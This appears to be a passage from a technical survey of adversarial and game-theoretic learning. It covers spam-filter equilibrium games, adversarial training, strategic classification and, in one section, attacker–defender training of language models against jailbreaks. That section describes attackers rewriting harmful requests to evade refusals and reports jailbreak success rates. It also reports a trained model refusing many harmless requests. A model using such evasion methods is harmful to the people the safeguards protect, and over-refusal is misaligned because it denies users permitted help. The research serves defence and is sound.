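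The adversary in Balcan and colleagues' game faces no penalty for its changes, so its best response jumps from one limit to the other when a weight changes sign. Adding a penalty makes the response gradual. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) uses such a penalty in a zero-sum game between a driving policy and an adversary that generates dangerous traffic situations. The adversary's regularised response takes the form of a smoothed minimum. The paper proves that the idealised training process is a contraction, meaning that every update shrinks the distance between any two starting points by at least a fixed factor, so the process converges to a unique equilibrium. The proof requires exact updates, but training a neural network on samples gives only approximate ones.

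Weak regularisation may not prevent cycling. *Which Nash Equilibrium?* (Leal, 2026) compared standard solvers on small zero-sum games with known equilibria, in which the players choose probabilities over a few moves. A solver without regularisation and one with a small fixed penalty settled in some games but cycled in others, and extra iterations didn't help. Strengthening the fixed penalty stopped the cycling but moved the result away from the equilibrium of the original game. A third solver penalised departures from a reference strategy and repeatedly reset the reference to the current strategy. It converged in all 180 randomly generated games once Leal matched its step size to the size of the payoffs. Nobody has shown that the same scheme would work for a filter with thousands of weights.

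Neural networks add a further complication, because training the same network twice against the same opponent gives different results. *No Convergence in Learned Eavesdropping-Detection Dynamics for BB84 Quantum Key Distribution* (2026) trained an eavesdropper and a detector in turn on a protocol for sharing encryption keys, and the detection rate had not settled after 20 rounds. Such swings may come from each player adapting to the other or from randomness in training. To check, the paper proposes retraining one player several times against an unchanged opponent. If the results vary as much as they do from round to round, randomness alone could explain the swings.

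### Adversarial training of neural networks

The usual method for making an image classifier robust also alternates between two steps. For each batch of training images, it searches for small changes that raise the network's loss, then adjusts the network to lower its loss on the changed images. Because the network typically gets only one small adjustment per batch, this method is closer to the single-step version in Balcan and colleagues' experiment than to the version in their theorem. Neither their theorem nor the uniqueness conditions cover neural networks, and there is no formula for the worst change to an image.

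The search for harmful changes is therefore only approximate, and a weak search can leave the classifier poorly defended. *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025) compared two ways of calculating how people would alter their data to get a favourable decision. A method based on Lagrangian duality found more of the cases where a successful change was possible than gradient descent did. Classifiers trained against the duality-based method were consistently more robust, although training for robustness sometimes reduced accuracy on unaltered data.

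*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) identifies a different fault in the adversary's objective. Ideally, the learner would minimise the error rate and the adversary would maximise it. Since the error rate has no useful gradient, both instead use the cross-entropy, which extends the logistic loss to more than two classes. The cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the zero-one loss. Lowering this bound limits the learner's errors, but the adversary can raise it without causing any.

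Suppose there are ten classes and the first is correct. One change to an image leaves the network with a probability of 0.11 for the correct class, 0.09 for the second and 0.10 for each of the others. Another gives 0.49 for the correct class, 0.51 for the second and 0 for the rest. Only the second change makes the network misclassify the image. The cross-entropy is 2.21 after the first change and 0.71 after the second, so an adversary that maximises it would choose the first. This cannot happen with two classes, as in a spam filter, because the loss then depends only on how far the correct class is ahead of or behind the other.

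Robey and colleagues therefore give the two players different objectives. The adversary maximises the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class, a difference that is positive exactly when the network makes a mistake. The learner still minimises the cross-entropy on the manipulated images. The game is no longer zero-sum, but the players' underlying aims are still opposed. In Brückner and colleagues' game, the aims themselves differ. The adversary in Robey and colleagues' game also sees the classifier before responding, so the solution is not a Nash equilibrium of a simultaneous-move game.

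When Robey and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the clearest benefit of the new objective was stability. In standard adversarial training, accuracy on altered test images often peaks and then falls as training continues, which researchers call robust overfitting. Under one common test attack, accuracy with the standard method fell from 46.7% at its best point to 39.9% at the end of training. With the new objective and the same number of search steps, it fell from 45.7% to 45.4%. Under a stronger attack, accuracy fell from 44.4% to 42.6% with the standard method and from 44.3% to 44.1% with the new one.

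So a learner who stops training at the right moment gains almost nothing from the new objective here. The method also needs a separate search for each wrong class, which means nine searches per image on CIFAR-10. Robey and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to the mismatched objective, and the results fit that explanation, but they come from one data set and one type of network. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) still describes the zero-sum formulation as ubiquitous.

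### Language models that train against each other

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but users find wordings that get around the refusals. A common defence is to train an attacking model to find such wordings, train the defending model on them, and repeat. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) criticise this alternation as inefficient and potentially unstable. They train both models at the same time instead.

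An earlier system, Self-RedTeam, treated the conflict as a zero-sum game in which a single model plays both attacker and defender. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) introduced the system and proves that at a Nash equilibrium the defender's answer to every prompt is safe. If a safe answer to every prompt exists, the defender can guarantee a reward of at least zero. If its equilibrium strategy gave an unsafe answer to some prompt, the attacker would switch to that prompt, so the two strategies would not be an equilibrium. "Safe" here means safe according to the model that assigns the rewards, and the paper acknowledges that an exact equilibrium is difficult to reach in practice.

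Paulus and colleagues argue that the game should not be zero-sum. Their attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request while keeping its meaning, and the defender should comply with harmless requests and answer harmful ones with safe, related information. In a zero-sum game, the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which would teach the defender little about harmful requests. So they reward the attacker for making the defender mistake one kind of request for the other. They use separate models for the attacker and defender because a model that is good at writing attacks is unlikely to be a safe defender.

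They also argue this game has exactly one equilibrium. Both players pay a penalty for moving away from their original behaviour, so the defender has one best way to answer each rewritten prompt, whatever other prompts the attacker sends. Once those answers are fixed, the attacker has one best way to rewrite each request, so training cannot get stuck in a cycle of responses.

This proof idealises the defender in two ways. It assumes the defender can choose its answer to each prompt separately, but a real network uses the same weights for all prompts, so improving one answer may worsen another. It also lets the best answer depend on the original request, which the defender does not see. If the same wording could come from a harmful or a harmless request, the best answer would depend on how often the attacker uses that wording for each kind of request, and each player's best choice would again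 depend on the other's.

The measured gains are nevertheless large. Paulus and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, and tested them on fixed sets of prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. The table gives the percentage of prompts that succeeded.

| Model and test set | Original model | Self-RedTeam | Joint training of separate models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, HarmBench | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 |
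| Qwen, WildJailbreak | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 |
| Qwen, Do Anything Now | 36.3 | 36.3 | 10.3 |
| Llama, HarmBench | 25.0 | 14.9 | 7.4 |
| Llama, WildJailbreak | 58.6 | 11.5 | 6.4 |
| Llama, Do Anything Now | 49.3 | 32.3 | 42.0 |

Three automated attacks that adapt to their target model succeeded on 45% to 62% of requests against the original Qwen model and on 7% to 25% against the trained one. Training hardly changed the general knowledge of either Qwen or Llama. However, Llama's compliance with harmless requests from WildJailbreak fell from 98.8% to 69.9%, so some of its added safety probably came from refusing more often. Qwen's compliance fell only from 100% to 94.4%.

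It is less clear how much of this is due to the game. When Paulus and colleagues kept the attacker fixed and trained only the Qwen defender, the attack success rates were 5.1% on HarmBench, 16.6% on WildJailbreak and 15.0% on Do Anything Now. Most of the improvement over the original model therefore didn't need an attacker that adapts, although adaptation roughly halved the remaining failures on WildJailbreak. They did not train the same two models in alternation, so the experiments do not directly test their criticism of it.

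Averaging the models' weights made a bigger difference than letting the attacker learn. The main version generates its training prompts and answers with a running average of each model's recent weights, which changes more gradually than the latest weights. Without the averaging, the success rates on the three test sets rose to 19.9%, 49.5% and 25.0%. Paulus and colleagues suggest that without it the models overfit to each other's most recent changes.

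## Tests of equilibrium classifiers on email spam

Brückner and colleagues tested Nash logistic regression and the Nash support vector machine on four collections of email from 1999 to 2010. Mail that old is a poor guide to today's spam, but these tests still appear to be the main evidence on whether this kind of equilibrium helps with real messages.

| Collection | Emails | Distinct words | Period |
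|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 169,612 | 541,713 | June 2007 to April 2010 |
| Mailing lists | 128,117 | 266,378 | April 1999 to May 2006 |
| Private | 108,178 | 582,100 | August 2005 to March 2010 |
| TREC 2007 | 75,496 | 214,839 | April to July 2007 |

The mailing-list collection combines legitimate messages from public lists with spam from a spam trap, which exists only to attract spam. The private collection contains newsletters and the researchers' own mail. TREC 2007 is a public benchmark. Each filter classified a message only by which words it contained, and usually trained on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the oldest part of a collection.

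The tests compared the equilibrium filters with four other classifiers. Two were an ordinary logistic regression and support vector machine. The third was the spam-only version of Globerson and Roweis's feature-deletion classifier. The fourth used the trigonometric loss of the Nash support vector machine but assumed no adversary, so comparing against it shows how much of any gain comes from the loss function alone.

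The experiments measure success by the F-measure, the harmonic mean of the share of spam that the filter blocks and the share of blocked mail that is spam. A filter with 90% on the first and 98% on the second scores about 0.94. The F-measure doesn't count the legitimate messages a filter delivers. According to Brückner, 65% to 77% of the mail in these collections is spam, so a filter that blocked every message would score between 0.79 and 0.87. The score also doesn't show how many legitimate messages a filter blocked, which may be what a provider cares about most.

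### Guessing the adversary's costs

Brückner and colleagues could not estimate ρ₊₁, the strength of the adversary's penalty for changing messages, from the slightly newer mail they held out for tuning. The strength of the learner's own penalty, ρ₋₁, was much easier to estimate. With ρ₊₁ fixed, the value they chose on held-out mail was close to the best value for later mail in all four collections.

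Timing may explain part of the difficulty. The training messages came from the oldest 2,000 emails in a collection and the held-out messages from the next 2,000. At each collection's average rate, 2,000 emails arrived in about two days for TREC 2007, 12 days for the provider and six weeks for the mailing lists. Spammers can hardly have adapted much in two days. A longer gap would give them more time, but the learner would then have to train on older mail. The mail would also change more for reasons unrelated to disguise, such as new products, and the learner could wrongly attribute these changes to a spammer who can disguise messages with little effort.

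Brückner and colleagues tested a wide range of values for ρ₋₁ and chose those that generally did best on held-out mail. They used 8 for Nash logistic regression and 2 for the Nash support vector machine on every collection. The model therefore applied the same penalty to spammers for disguising a message in 1999 as in 2007.

A learner that does not know the adversary's costs can also assign probabilities to their possible values, as Großhans, Sawade and colleagues (2013) do in *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems*. The learner still needs a source for those probabilities, and the held-out mail in these experiments would have been little help.

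### Tests against the model's own adversary

The first comparison used an artificial adversary. The learner trained an ordinary filter and an equilibrium filter on one sample of 400 messages. The adversary took a separate sample of 400 from the same period and computed its equilibrium changes to those messages. Brückner and colleagues then scored both filters on the adversary's messages, with and without the changes, and repeated this 100 times for each collection. The table gives the average F-measures.

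| Collection and type of filter | Ordinary, unchanged mail | Equilibrium, unchanged mail | Ordinary, changed mail | Equilibrium, changed mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider, logistic regression | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Provider, support vector machine | 0.955 | 0.939 | 0.928 | 0.939 |
| Mailing lists, logistic regression | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Mailing lists, support vector machine | 0.987 | 0.985 | 0.961 | 0.976 |
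| Private, logistic regression | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| Private, support vector machine | 0.961 | 0.957 | 0.932 | 0.936 |
| TREC 2007, logistic regression | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |
| TREC 2007, support vector machine | 0.979 | 0.981 | 0.960 | 0.968 |

On the provider's mail, the adversary's changes lowered the score of ordinary logistic regression from 0.957 to 0.912. The Nash version scored 0.924 on unchanged mail and 0.925 on changed mail, so it was 0.033 worse than the ordinary version without the adversary and 0.013 better with it. If the scores are averaged over time, the Nash version scores higher overall only when the adversary is active more than about 72% of the time. On the mailing lists, where the Nash version scored only 0.003 lower on unchanged mail, the threshold is 14%.

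The Nash support vector machine lost less than Nash logistic regression on unchanged mail in every collection, and it lost nothing on TREC 2007. But its advantage on changed mail was slightly smaller than that of Nash logistic regression in three of the four collections.

This test favors the equilibrium filters because the attack came from the model they trained on, with the same loss function, penalty and value of ρ₊₁ that the learner assumed. The results still show that the two sides need not work from the same messages, which is useful because no spammer has the provider's archive. The test also favors the ordinary filters in one way, because the adversary was responding to an equilibrium filter. A spammer who had studied the ordinary filter might have lowered its score further.

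The changes were quite large. The next table gives the average number of words the adversary added to and deleted from each spam message.

| Collection | Nash logistic regression: added, deleted | Nash support vector machine: added, deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | 22.5, 31.2 | 17.9, 23.8 |
| Mailing lists | 8.6, 10.9 | 6.9, 8.4 |
| Private | 24.3, 11.2 | 15.6, 7.3 |
| TREC 2007 | 15.0, 11.4 | 11.1, 8.4 |

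The adversary facing the Nash support vector machine again hardly changed legitimate messages, adding or deleting at most half a word on average. ρ₊₁ was the same for every collection, and Brückner attributes the differences between collections to the learner's regularisation, which he tuned separately for each.

These counts are sums of fractions, so reducing 238 words by a tenth each counts the same as deleting 23.8 words. The squared-distance penalty is smaller for many small changes than for a few large ones with the same total, so the attack in this test included fractional changes that nobody could make to an actual message.

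### Tests on later mail

The second comparison avoids this problem because it uses spam that people really sent. Brückner and colleagues trained each type of filter on 20 samples of old mail and tested the filters on the rest of the collection, which they divided into 20 consecutive periods. For each period, they tested whether the average scores of two filter types differed significantly at the 5% level. The four collections gave 80 comparisons for each pair of filter types. The table gives the equilibrium filters' significant wins and losses.

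| | Ordinary support vector machine | Ordinary logistic regression | Trigonometric loss, no adversary | Feature deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash support vector machine** | 65 won, 2 lost | 71 won, 2 lost | 74 won, 2 lost | 57 won, 3 lost |
| **Nash logistic regression** | 57 won, 8 lost | 59 won, 5 lost | 70 won, 2 lost | 57 won, 5 lost |

The Nash support vector machine also beat Nash logistic regression 30 times and lost to it 22 times. The filter with the trigonometric loss but no adversary came last overall, so the loss function alone cannot explain why the Nash support vector machine did well. The feature-deletion classifier lost to the ordinary support vector machine 30 times and beat it 20 times, which fits Brückner and colleagues' complaint that worst-case training is too pessimistic.

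The advantage was clearest on the provider's mail. On TREC 2007 the methods performed about equally well, with the Nash support vector machine slightly ahead. Brückner and colleagues think the mail changed too little over the three months this collection covers for an equilibrium filter to help much.

Equally good filters would be very unlikely to produce a score of 65 to 2 by chance, but the 80 comparisons are not independent. The same trained filters appear in all 20 periods of a collection, and spam in one period resembles spam in the next. The significance tests show that the result would probably hold for another 400 messages from the same older mail, but not whether it would hold for a different history of spam. The only evidence on that comes from four collections, one of which showed little difference. The count of wins also doesn't measure how large they were.

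### Why the equilibrium filters did better

Better results on later mail do not show that spammers were playing an equilibrium. Spammers wrote the mail in these collections before the experiment, against whatever filters providers used at the time, so none of it responded to a Nash filter. At most, the results show that spammers' actual changes resembled the predicted ones closely enough for the filter to benefit. Some of those changes, such as the shift to new products that Brückner suspected, may have had nothing to do with filters.

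A more mundane explanation is the change in the proportion of spam. The filters trained on samples that were half spam, but most of the later mail was spam. A filter can then raise its F-measure just by blocking more readily. Equilibrium training tends to make a filter do this, since it moves spam towards the boundary and leaves legitimate mail almost where it was. The F-measure alone cannot distinguish this effect from a better choice of weights.

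Brückner also ran nearly the same test on later mail with games in which the learner moves first and the adversary sees the filter before responding. In one version, the adversary's loss is the decision value, so its best response lowers the decision value of every message, spam or not, by the same amount, ‖w‖²/ρ₊₁. The learner therefore trains as usual, except that spam must lie further beyond the boundary than legitimate mail. This filter beat the ordinary support vector machine 51 times and lost 9 times. Much of the benefit may therefore come from stricter treatment of spam in general, rather than from predicting in detail how spammers will rewrite it.

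With a logistic loss for the adversary, the first-mover filter beat the ordinary support vector machine 63 times and lost 5 times, almost the same record as the Nash support vector machine. Brückner did not compare the first-mover and Nash filters directly. Since both did so well, the results give little reason to prefer a game with simultaneous moves to one in which the learner goes first. They give somewhat more reason to model the adversary's own interests. A first-mover filter built for an adversary whose loss is exactly opposed to the learner's beat the ordinary support vector machine only 26 times and lost 11 times. Against the first-mover filter with the logistic loss, it won 9 times and lost 48 times.

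The earlier experiments by Brückner and Scheffer are useful here because they used AUC, a measure that does not depend on the filter's threshold for blocking a message. AUC is the probability that a filter gives a randomly chosen spam message a higher decision value than a randomly chosen legitimate one. Brückner and Scheffer trained filters on 200 messages at a time from collections of 65,000 public emails (2000 to 2002) and 40,000 private emails (2000 to 2007). Their adversary could weaken or strengthen the words already in a spam message by up to half, but could not add new ones.

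All the game-based filters, including the feature-deletion classifier, significantly outperformed ordinary logistic regression and the support vector machine on later mail. A tendency to block mail therefore cannot fully explain the results, at least for those collections. But all the scores were around 0.98 or higher, which left little room for improvement. The filter that gave the adversary its own loss function did no better than one that assumed exactly opposed losses and a penalty for changing messages, and it did slightly worse on the public mail.

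The results changed when Brückner and Scheffer added the provider's storage costs, which depended on file size and did not affect the spammer. At almost every threshold, the Nash filter needed less storage than its rivals to deliver the same share of legitimate mail, and the difference was often several standard errors. It also beat versions of logistic regression and the support vector machine that accounted for storage but not for the adversary. Because file sizes are easy to measure, the learner did not have to guess this difference between its interests and the spammer's.

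### More data, more time and weaker regularisation

The advantage of the equilibrium filters shrank as the training sample grew. Brückner and colleagues trained filters on between 50 and 3,200 of the provider's emails and found the greatest benefit with small and medium samples. This suggests that the ordinary filters did worse partly because they had too few examples. A filter cannot learn what spammers will do later from more mail of the same earlier period, but it can learn more signs of spam, which leaves the spammer more to hide.

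A large provider has far more than 400 labelled messages and can retrain its filter as new ones arrive. The filters in these experiments never learned from later mail, even though the mailing-list test continued for almost seven years after training. The results therefore do not show whether an equilibrium filter would beat an ordinary one that the provider updates every week.

Equilibrium training with the line-search solver also took up to 150 times as long as ordinary training. This is practical for 400 emails, but the extra time is harder to justify for larger samples, where the benefit is smaller.

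Both solvers still found a single filter when regularisation was up to four times weaker than the uniqueness bound requires, but Brückner and colleagues could not tell whether the equilibrium was still unique or the solvers just never found another. They report that the failures appeared at 8 and 16 times weaker. (The legend of their graph labels these cases 16 and 64.)

The experiments include settings this weak. To plot how the number of changed words depends on ρ₊₁, Brückner and colleagues fixed ρ₋₁ at 1/n, which is 1/400 for their samples. When ρ₊₁ is 8, this setting is 50 times weaker than the bound requires, so the theory does not guarantee a unique equilibrium.

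### Later comparisons

No independent group seems to have repeated the tests on later mail, but other researchers attacked the Nash support vector machine directly in experiments with randomised players. On TREC 2007 mail, it resisted the attacks no better than an ordinary support vector machine. The feature-deletion classifier resisted them better than both, although it had performed poorly in 2012. The attacker in those experiments knew the filter's weights, which the simultaneous game rules out, but a spammer who can send test messages may learn much about them.

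Most of the other follow-up work changes the game. *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games* (2021) used real spam to compare algorithms for a learner who is uncertain about the adversary's costs, with a Nash filter and ordinary regression as baselines. It reports that its new algorithm outperformed the one by Großhans and colleagues. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (2024) extends the first-mover game, in which the learner expects the spammer to see the filter. *A Single-Loop Gradient Algorithm for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization via Smooth Approximation* (2025) applies a related model to four public spam collections, including TREC 2007 and the mailing-list data that Dalvi and colleagues used in 2004. Like Brückner's game, this model assumes that every sender, honest or not, wants the message delivered.

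An outside group repeating the 2012 tests could start with TREC 2007, the only standard benchmark among the four collections. But the equilibrium filters gained least on that collection, so a fair replication would need several years of dated mail from a real provider.

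## What changes when one player moves first or does not know the other's costs

The simultaneous game suits a provider that can keep its filter secret until the spammer has sent the mail. But spammers can often test the filter by opening accounts with the provider, sending themselves several versions of an advertisement and seeing which ones arrive. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, model the extreme case, in which the learner commits to a filter and the adversary studies it before changing the data. In a Stackelberg game, the player who commits first is called the leader and the other is called the follower.

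### Committing to a filter

In the one-message example, where the spam starts at x = 1 and both regularisation strengths are 1, simultaneous play led to w ≈ 0.346 and ẋ ≈ 0.803, at a cost of 0.624 to the learner. A learner who moves first can work out the spammer's response to any weight, because that response solves

ẋ = 1 − w/(1 + exp(−wẋ))

Write ẋ(w) for the solution. The leader minimises its own cost with this response built in:

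log(1 + exp(−wẋ(w))) + ½w²

The minimum is at w ≈ 0.290. The spammer responds with ẋ ≈ 0.837, and the learner's cost is 0.621.

A learner that moves first chooses a smaller weight w than at the Nash equilibrium because its choice influences the spammer's message. If the message stayed fixed, reducing w slightly from its equilibrium value would make almost no difference to the learner. But a smaller weight gives the spammer less reason to disguise the message, so the message becomes easier to catch. The spammer also benefits, as its cost falls from 0.861 to 0.835.

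A leader who predicts the response correctly can never do worse than at a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies. The learner, for example, could commit to the equilibrium weight of 0.346. The spammer would respond with 0.803 and the learner's cost would be 0.624 as before, so the learner would choose another weight only if it lowered that cost. The argument requires the follower to have a single best response to each filter, which the premises of Lemma 1 guarantee. The argument doesn't cover equilibria in mixed strategies. In the word-list game, a learner who openly commits to list A lets all the spam through, whereas the coin-tossing equilibrium stops half of it.

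Moving first also removes the need for a unique equilibrium. In the greeting example, the filter and the honest sender had no way to coordinate on one of two equally good conventions. If the filter visibly penalises long greetings, the sender writes a short one. In the game where "pills" occurs 14 times, the leader can commit to the light filter from the equilibrium that both players prefer, and the spammer then has no reason to respond with the heavy disguise from another equilibrium.

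These benefits depend on the learner keeping its commitment. Once the spammer has settled on ẋ = 0.837, the learner's best response is to raise its weight from 0.290 to about 0.357. A provider that can quietly retrain its filter would be tempted to do so, and a spammer who expects this has no reason to treat the lower weight as final.

The spammer must also observe the learner's weight for commitment to help. If it plays its part of the simultaneous equilibrium instead, the learner's cost is 0.6255 with the leader's weight of 0.290 and 0.6237 with the equilibrium weight. If the spammer observes the weight of 0.290 and responds to it, the learner's cost is 0.6211. Committing to 0.290 therefore lowers the learner's average cost if the spammer observes the weight more than about 41% of the time.

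A larger danger is that the learner may be wrong about the spammer's costs. Suppose the learner in the "pills" game commits to the light filter, with w = 0.61, and expects the spammer to keep about 7.9 of the 14 occurrences. If the penalty for disguise is half as strong as the learner thinks, the spammer keeps only about 3.3, and the learner's cost is about 0.15 instead of 0.03. Nash equilibrium filters depend on the same guess, so changing the order of moves doesn't remove this problem.

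### Solving the leader's problem

With many messages, the leader has to solve

min over w of max over Ḋ in R(w) of θ₋₁(w, Ḋ)

where R(w) is the set of changes that minimise the adversary's cost when the filter is w. If the adversary is indifferent between several responses, the leader plans for the one that hurts it most. This is a bilevel problem, meaning that one optimisation problem contains another as a constraint. Such problems are computationally intractable in general, even when every cost and constraint is linear.

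Brückner and Scheffer simplify the problem by using the squared-distance penalty. As in the simultaneous game, the adversary shifts each message along w, so a single number τᵢ describes its response to message i:

ẋᵢ = xᵢ + τᵢw, where τᵢ = −(n c₊₁,ᵢ/ρ₊₁) ℓ′₊₁(w·xᵢ + τᵢ‖w‖²)

In the one-message example, τ is about −0.56, so the message moves from 1 to 1 − 0.56 × 0.290 ≈ 0.837. For 400 emails, 400 numbers describe the adversary's whole response, however many words the emails contain. The learner can put these equations into its own training problem and solve for w and the τᵢ together. But the combined problem isn't convex, so a standard solver may stop at a local optimum that isn't the best solution overall. The Nash solvers are guaranteed to reach the equilibrium when the uniqueness conditions hold.

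The 2011 paper also makes the direct comparison with a Nash filter that Brückner left out of *Prediction Games*. It used the same four email collections and 80 comparisons on later mail, with the 2009 version of Nash logistic regression. The table lists significant wins and losses for the Nash filter and for three first-mover filters, which differ in the loss they assign to the adversary.

| Filter | Against Nash logistic regression | Against ordinary logistic regression | Against ordinary support vector machine |
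|---|---|---|---|
| First mover, logistic loss | 16 won, 14 lost | 57 won, 5 lost | 69 won, 6 lost |
| First mover, linear loss | 17 won, 33 lost | 48 won, 6 lost | 54 won, 6 lost |
| First mover, loss opposed to the learner's | 2 won, 57 lost | 29 won, 0 lost | 50 won, 8 lost |
| Nash logistic regression | – | 72 won, 0 lost | 72 won, 0 lost |

Brückner and Scheffer point out that the first-mover filter with the logistic loss won more often than it lost against every rival. But its record against the Nash filter, 16 wins and 14 losses with 50 comparisons undecided, amounts to a tie, and the Nash filter did better against the ordinary methods. The Nash filter also did much better against the ordinary support vector machine than in the 2012 tests, so details of tuning and design change these counts by more than the difference between 16 and 14.

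Compared with the Nash filter, the filter that assumed directly opposed losses did far worse than the other two did. This again suggests that the adversary's aims matter more than the order of moves.

As in the 2012 tests, none of the spam was a response to the filters being compared, so the experiments did not fairly test either order of moves. The learners also tuned their regularisation on parts of the training sample, which could provide even less information about how spammers would respond than the slightly newer mail used for tuning in 2012.

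### Publishing the rule

A bank or a university often can't keep its decision rule secret. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, study decisions about people who know the rule and can change the information it uses. In their example, a school notices that pupils from homes with many books do well. If the school selects on the number of books, parents can buy books that nobody will read.

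One player, Jury, first publishes a classifier f. The other player, Contestant, has features x and can then change them to x′ at a cost c(x, x′). Acceptance counts as +1 and rejection as −1, so Contestant gains 2 by turning a rejection into an acceptance and does so only if the change costs less than 2. Jury wants f(x′) to equal h(x), the correct decision for Contestant's original features, as often as possible.

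Suppose the school should admit children from homes with more than 100 books, and each extra book costs parents 0.04. Parents will buy up to 49 books to get a place, but not 50, which would cost the full 2 that a place is worth. If the school publishes a threshold of 100, every home with more than 50 books gets in. If it publishes 150, which is stricter than the correct cutoff, homes with more than 100 books buy any they lack and get in, while the others buy none, so every decision is correct.

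A family with 110 books has to buy 40 more to get a place that its child deserved anyway. Jury's payoff counts only correct decisions, so it does not include this wasted expense.

The result also depends on the price of books. If they cost 0.02 each, parents buy up to 99, and the school, using a threshold of 150, admits every home that already had more than 50. If they cost 0.08, parents buy at most 24, and the school wrongly rejects homes that already had 101 to 125.

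Brückner and Scheffer's leader chooses a linear filter that minimises a smooth loss on a transformed training sample. In Hardt and colleagues' model, Jury can choose any classifier, and its payoff is the share of correct decisions in the whole population. They call the best accuracy Jury could reach with full information the strategic maximum. Their setup lets them guarantee that, with high probability, an algorithm given only a sample of labelled examples and the cost function comes within any chosen margin of that maximum.

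The guarantee applies to separable costs, which have the form

c(x, x′) = max(0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x))

The cost of books is separable, with c₁ and c₂ both equal to the price of all the books in the home. Separable costs make the problem much simpler. Let t be the lowest value of c₂ among all the profiles that the published rule accepts. If keeping one's own profile costs nothing, a person can reach acceptance for less than 2 exactly when c₁(x) is above t − 2. So any rule Jury publishes ends up accepting the people with c₁(x) above some threshold, and Jury only has to find the best threshold from the sample. This is easy even if the true rule h is so complicated that no efficient algorithm could learn it.

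But the strategic maximum may be low. If parents' spending power has little to do with how well their children learn, no threshold on it will select good pupils, and the algorithm will come very close to an optimum that is of little use. Hardt and colleagues accept that, in some cases, their analysis may show that a good classifier has to be secret.

The problem is harder for general costs. They prove that closely approximating the strategic maximum is NP-hard even if the cost is a metric (a distance that is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality). No efficient algorithm can do it unless P = NP. The squared distance in the prediction game isn't separable, so neither paper's results imply the other's.

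Hardt and colleagues also tried the method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They assigned high costs to changes that would defeat the spammer's purpose, such as removing a link to malware. They then deliberately gave the model incorrect assumptions about both the costs and the amount of gaming. Their classifier was still more accurate than a support vector machine once there was even a small amount of gaming, and mixtures of the two often gave a good compromise.

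### Revealing a random choice

A learner can also publish the odds with which it will choose between rules. It then has to decide whether to reveal the result of the draw before people respond. In the word-list game it clearly should not, because a spammer who sees which list the coin has selected will disguise the words on that list and all the spam will get through.

*On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* by Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026) studies a setting where the opposite holds. An opponent chooses the applicants, who arrive one at a time and can each switch only to certain other profiles. The learner's regret is the number of mistakes it makes beyond those of the best fixed rule, with applicants also responding to that rule. Hutton and colleagues credit Ahmadi and others (2023) with showing that a learner who reveals its random draw can achieve sublinear regret,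 meaning that regret per applicant shrinks towards zero over time, while a learner who hides the draw may have regret that grows in proportion to the number of applicants.

An invented example shows how hiding the requirement can hurt. A lender could ask for any of ten certificates. Qualified applicants have none but can obtain any one they choose. Each unqualified applicant already has one, can't get another, and can leave it out of the application. If the lender draws one certificate at random for each applicant and announces it, every qualified applicant obtains that certificate and gets a loan. An unqualified applicant has a one-in-ten chance of a loan, because the certificate drawn must match the one they already have.

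Suppose the lender keeps the draw secret. Let m be the highest probability with which it accepts any kind of application, with or without a certificate. Qualified applicants are accepted with probability at most m, and some unqualified applicants can get accepted with probability m. If m is below one half, the opponent sends qualified applicants, and otherwise it sends those unqualified applicants. Either way, the lender is wrong at least half the time. A fixed, published rule that accepts one well-chosen certificate would be wrong at most a tenth of the time.

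Revealing the draw helps here because the lender wants qualified people to respond to the rule. In the word-list game, only the spammer responds, and the learner wants the spammer to fail. Low regret does not justify announcing a spam filter's draws, because regret depends on the benchmark. Any fixed list that the spammer can see lets through all the spam, so a learner that reveals its coin toss has no regret, although its filter is useless.

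Hutton and colleagues improve the earlier guarantee on regret. For T applicants and a given set of rules, that guarantee grew roughly as T to the power ¾. Theirs grows as the square root of T, which is also the best possible rate when nobody manipulates anything. For 10,000 applicants, ignoring logarithms and constants, the guarantee falls from 1,000 to 100. To achieve this, the learner must sometimes use rules outside the set against which its regret is measured.

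They also give a simple algorithm for the case where one of n candidate rules makes no mistakes. Most of the time it picks at random from the rules that have not yet failed. Occasionally it accepts everyone, so nobody has a reason to manipulate and the learner sees the applicant's true features. It then discards every rule that would have misjudged that applicant. With 1,000 candidate rules and 10,000 applicants, it accepts everyone about 2.6% of the time, and by the argument in their proof it makes at most about 530 mistakes on average. Trying the rules one after another could lead to almost 1,000. However, few lenders would approve about one in forty applicants unseen. Randomising also stops helping once the number of applicants, T, is large enough, because every learner then faces the same lower bound on mistakes as one that never randomises.

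### Secret, probed and published filters

Hardt and colleagues regard secrecy as an unreliable defence, because a classifier's details may leak and outsiders can learn a lot from its decisions. Rios Insua and colleagues distinguish attackers with full knowledge of the system, attackers who can only query it, and those in between. They consider the last group the most common in security. They also describe work by Lowd and Meek, who showed in 2005 that an adversary can find good attacks on a linear classifier just by sending queries and observing the answers.

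The simultaneous game fits a filter that spammers can't test before a campaign. The game in which the learner moves first fits a published credit rule, and publication makes the commitment believable because the lender can't easily change the rule without anyone noticing. If spammers can probe a filter, the choice of game depends on how many tests they can run before the provider retrains it. A spammer who can send thousands of test messages a day against a filter that changes once a month will end up knowing the filter almost fully, while one whose account gets blocked after the third message has to guess most of its weights. Treating the blocked spammer as fully informed is too pessimistic, but Brückner and Scheffer warn that treating the well-informed spammer as ignorant removes every guarantee that the Nash filter had.

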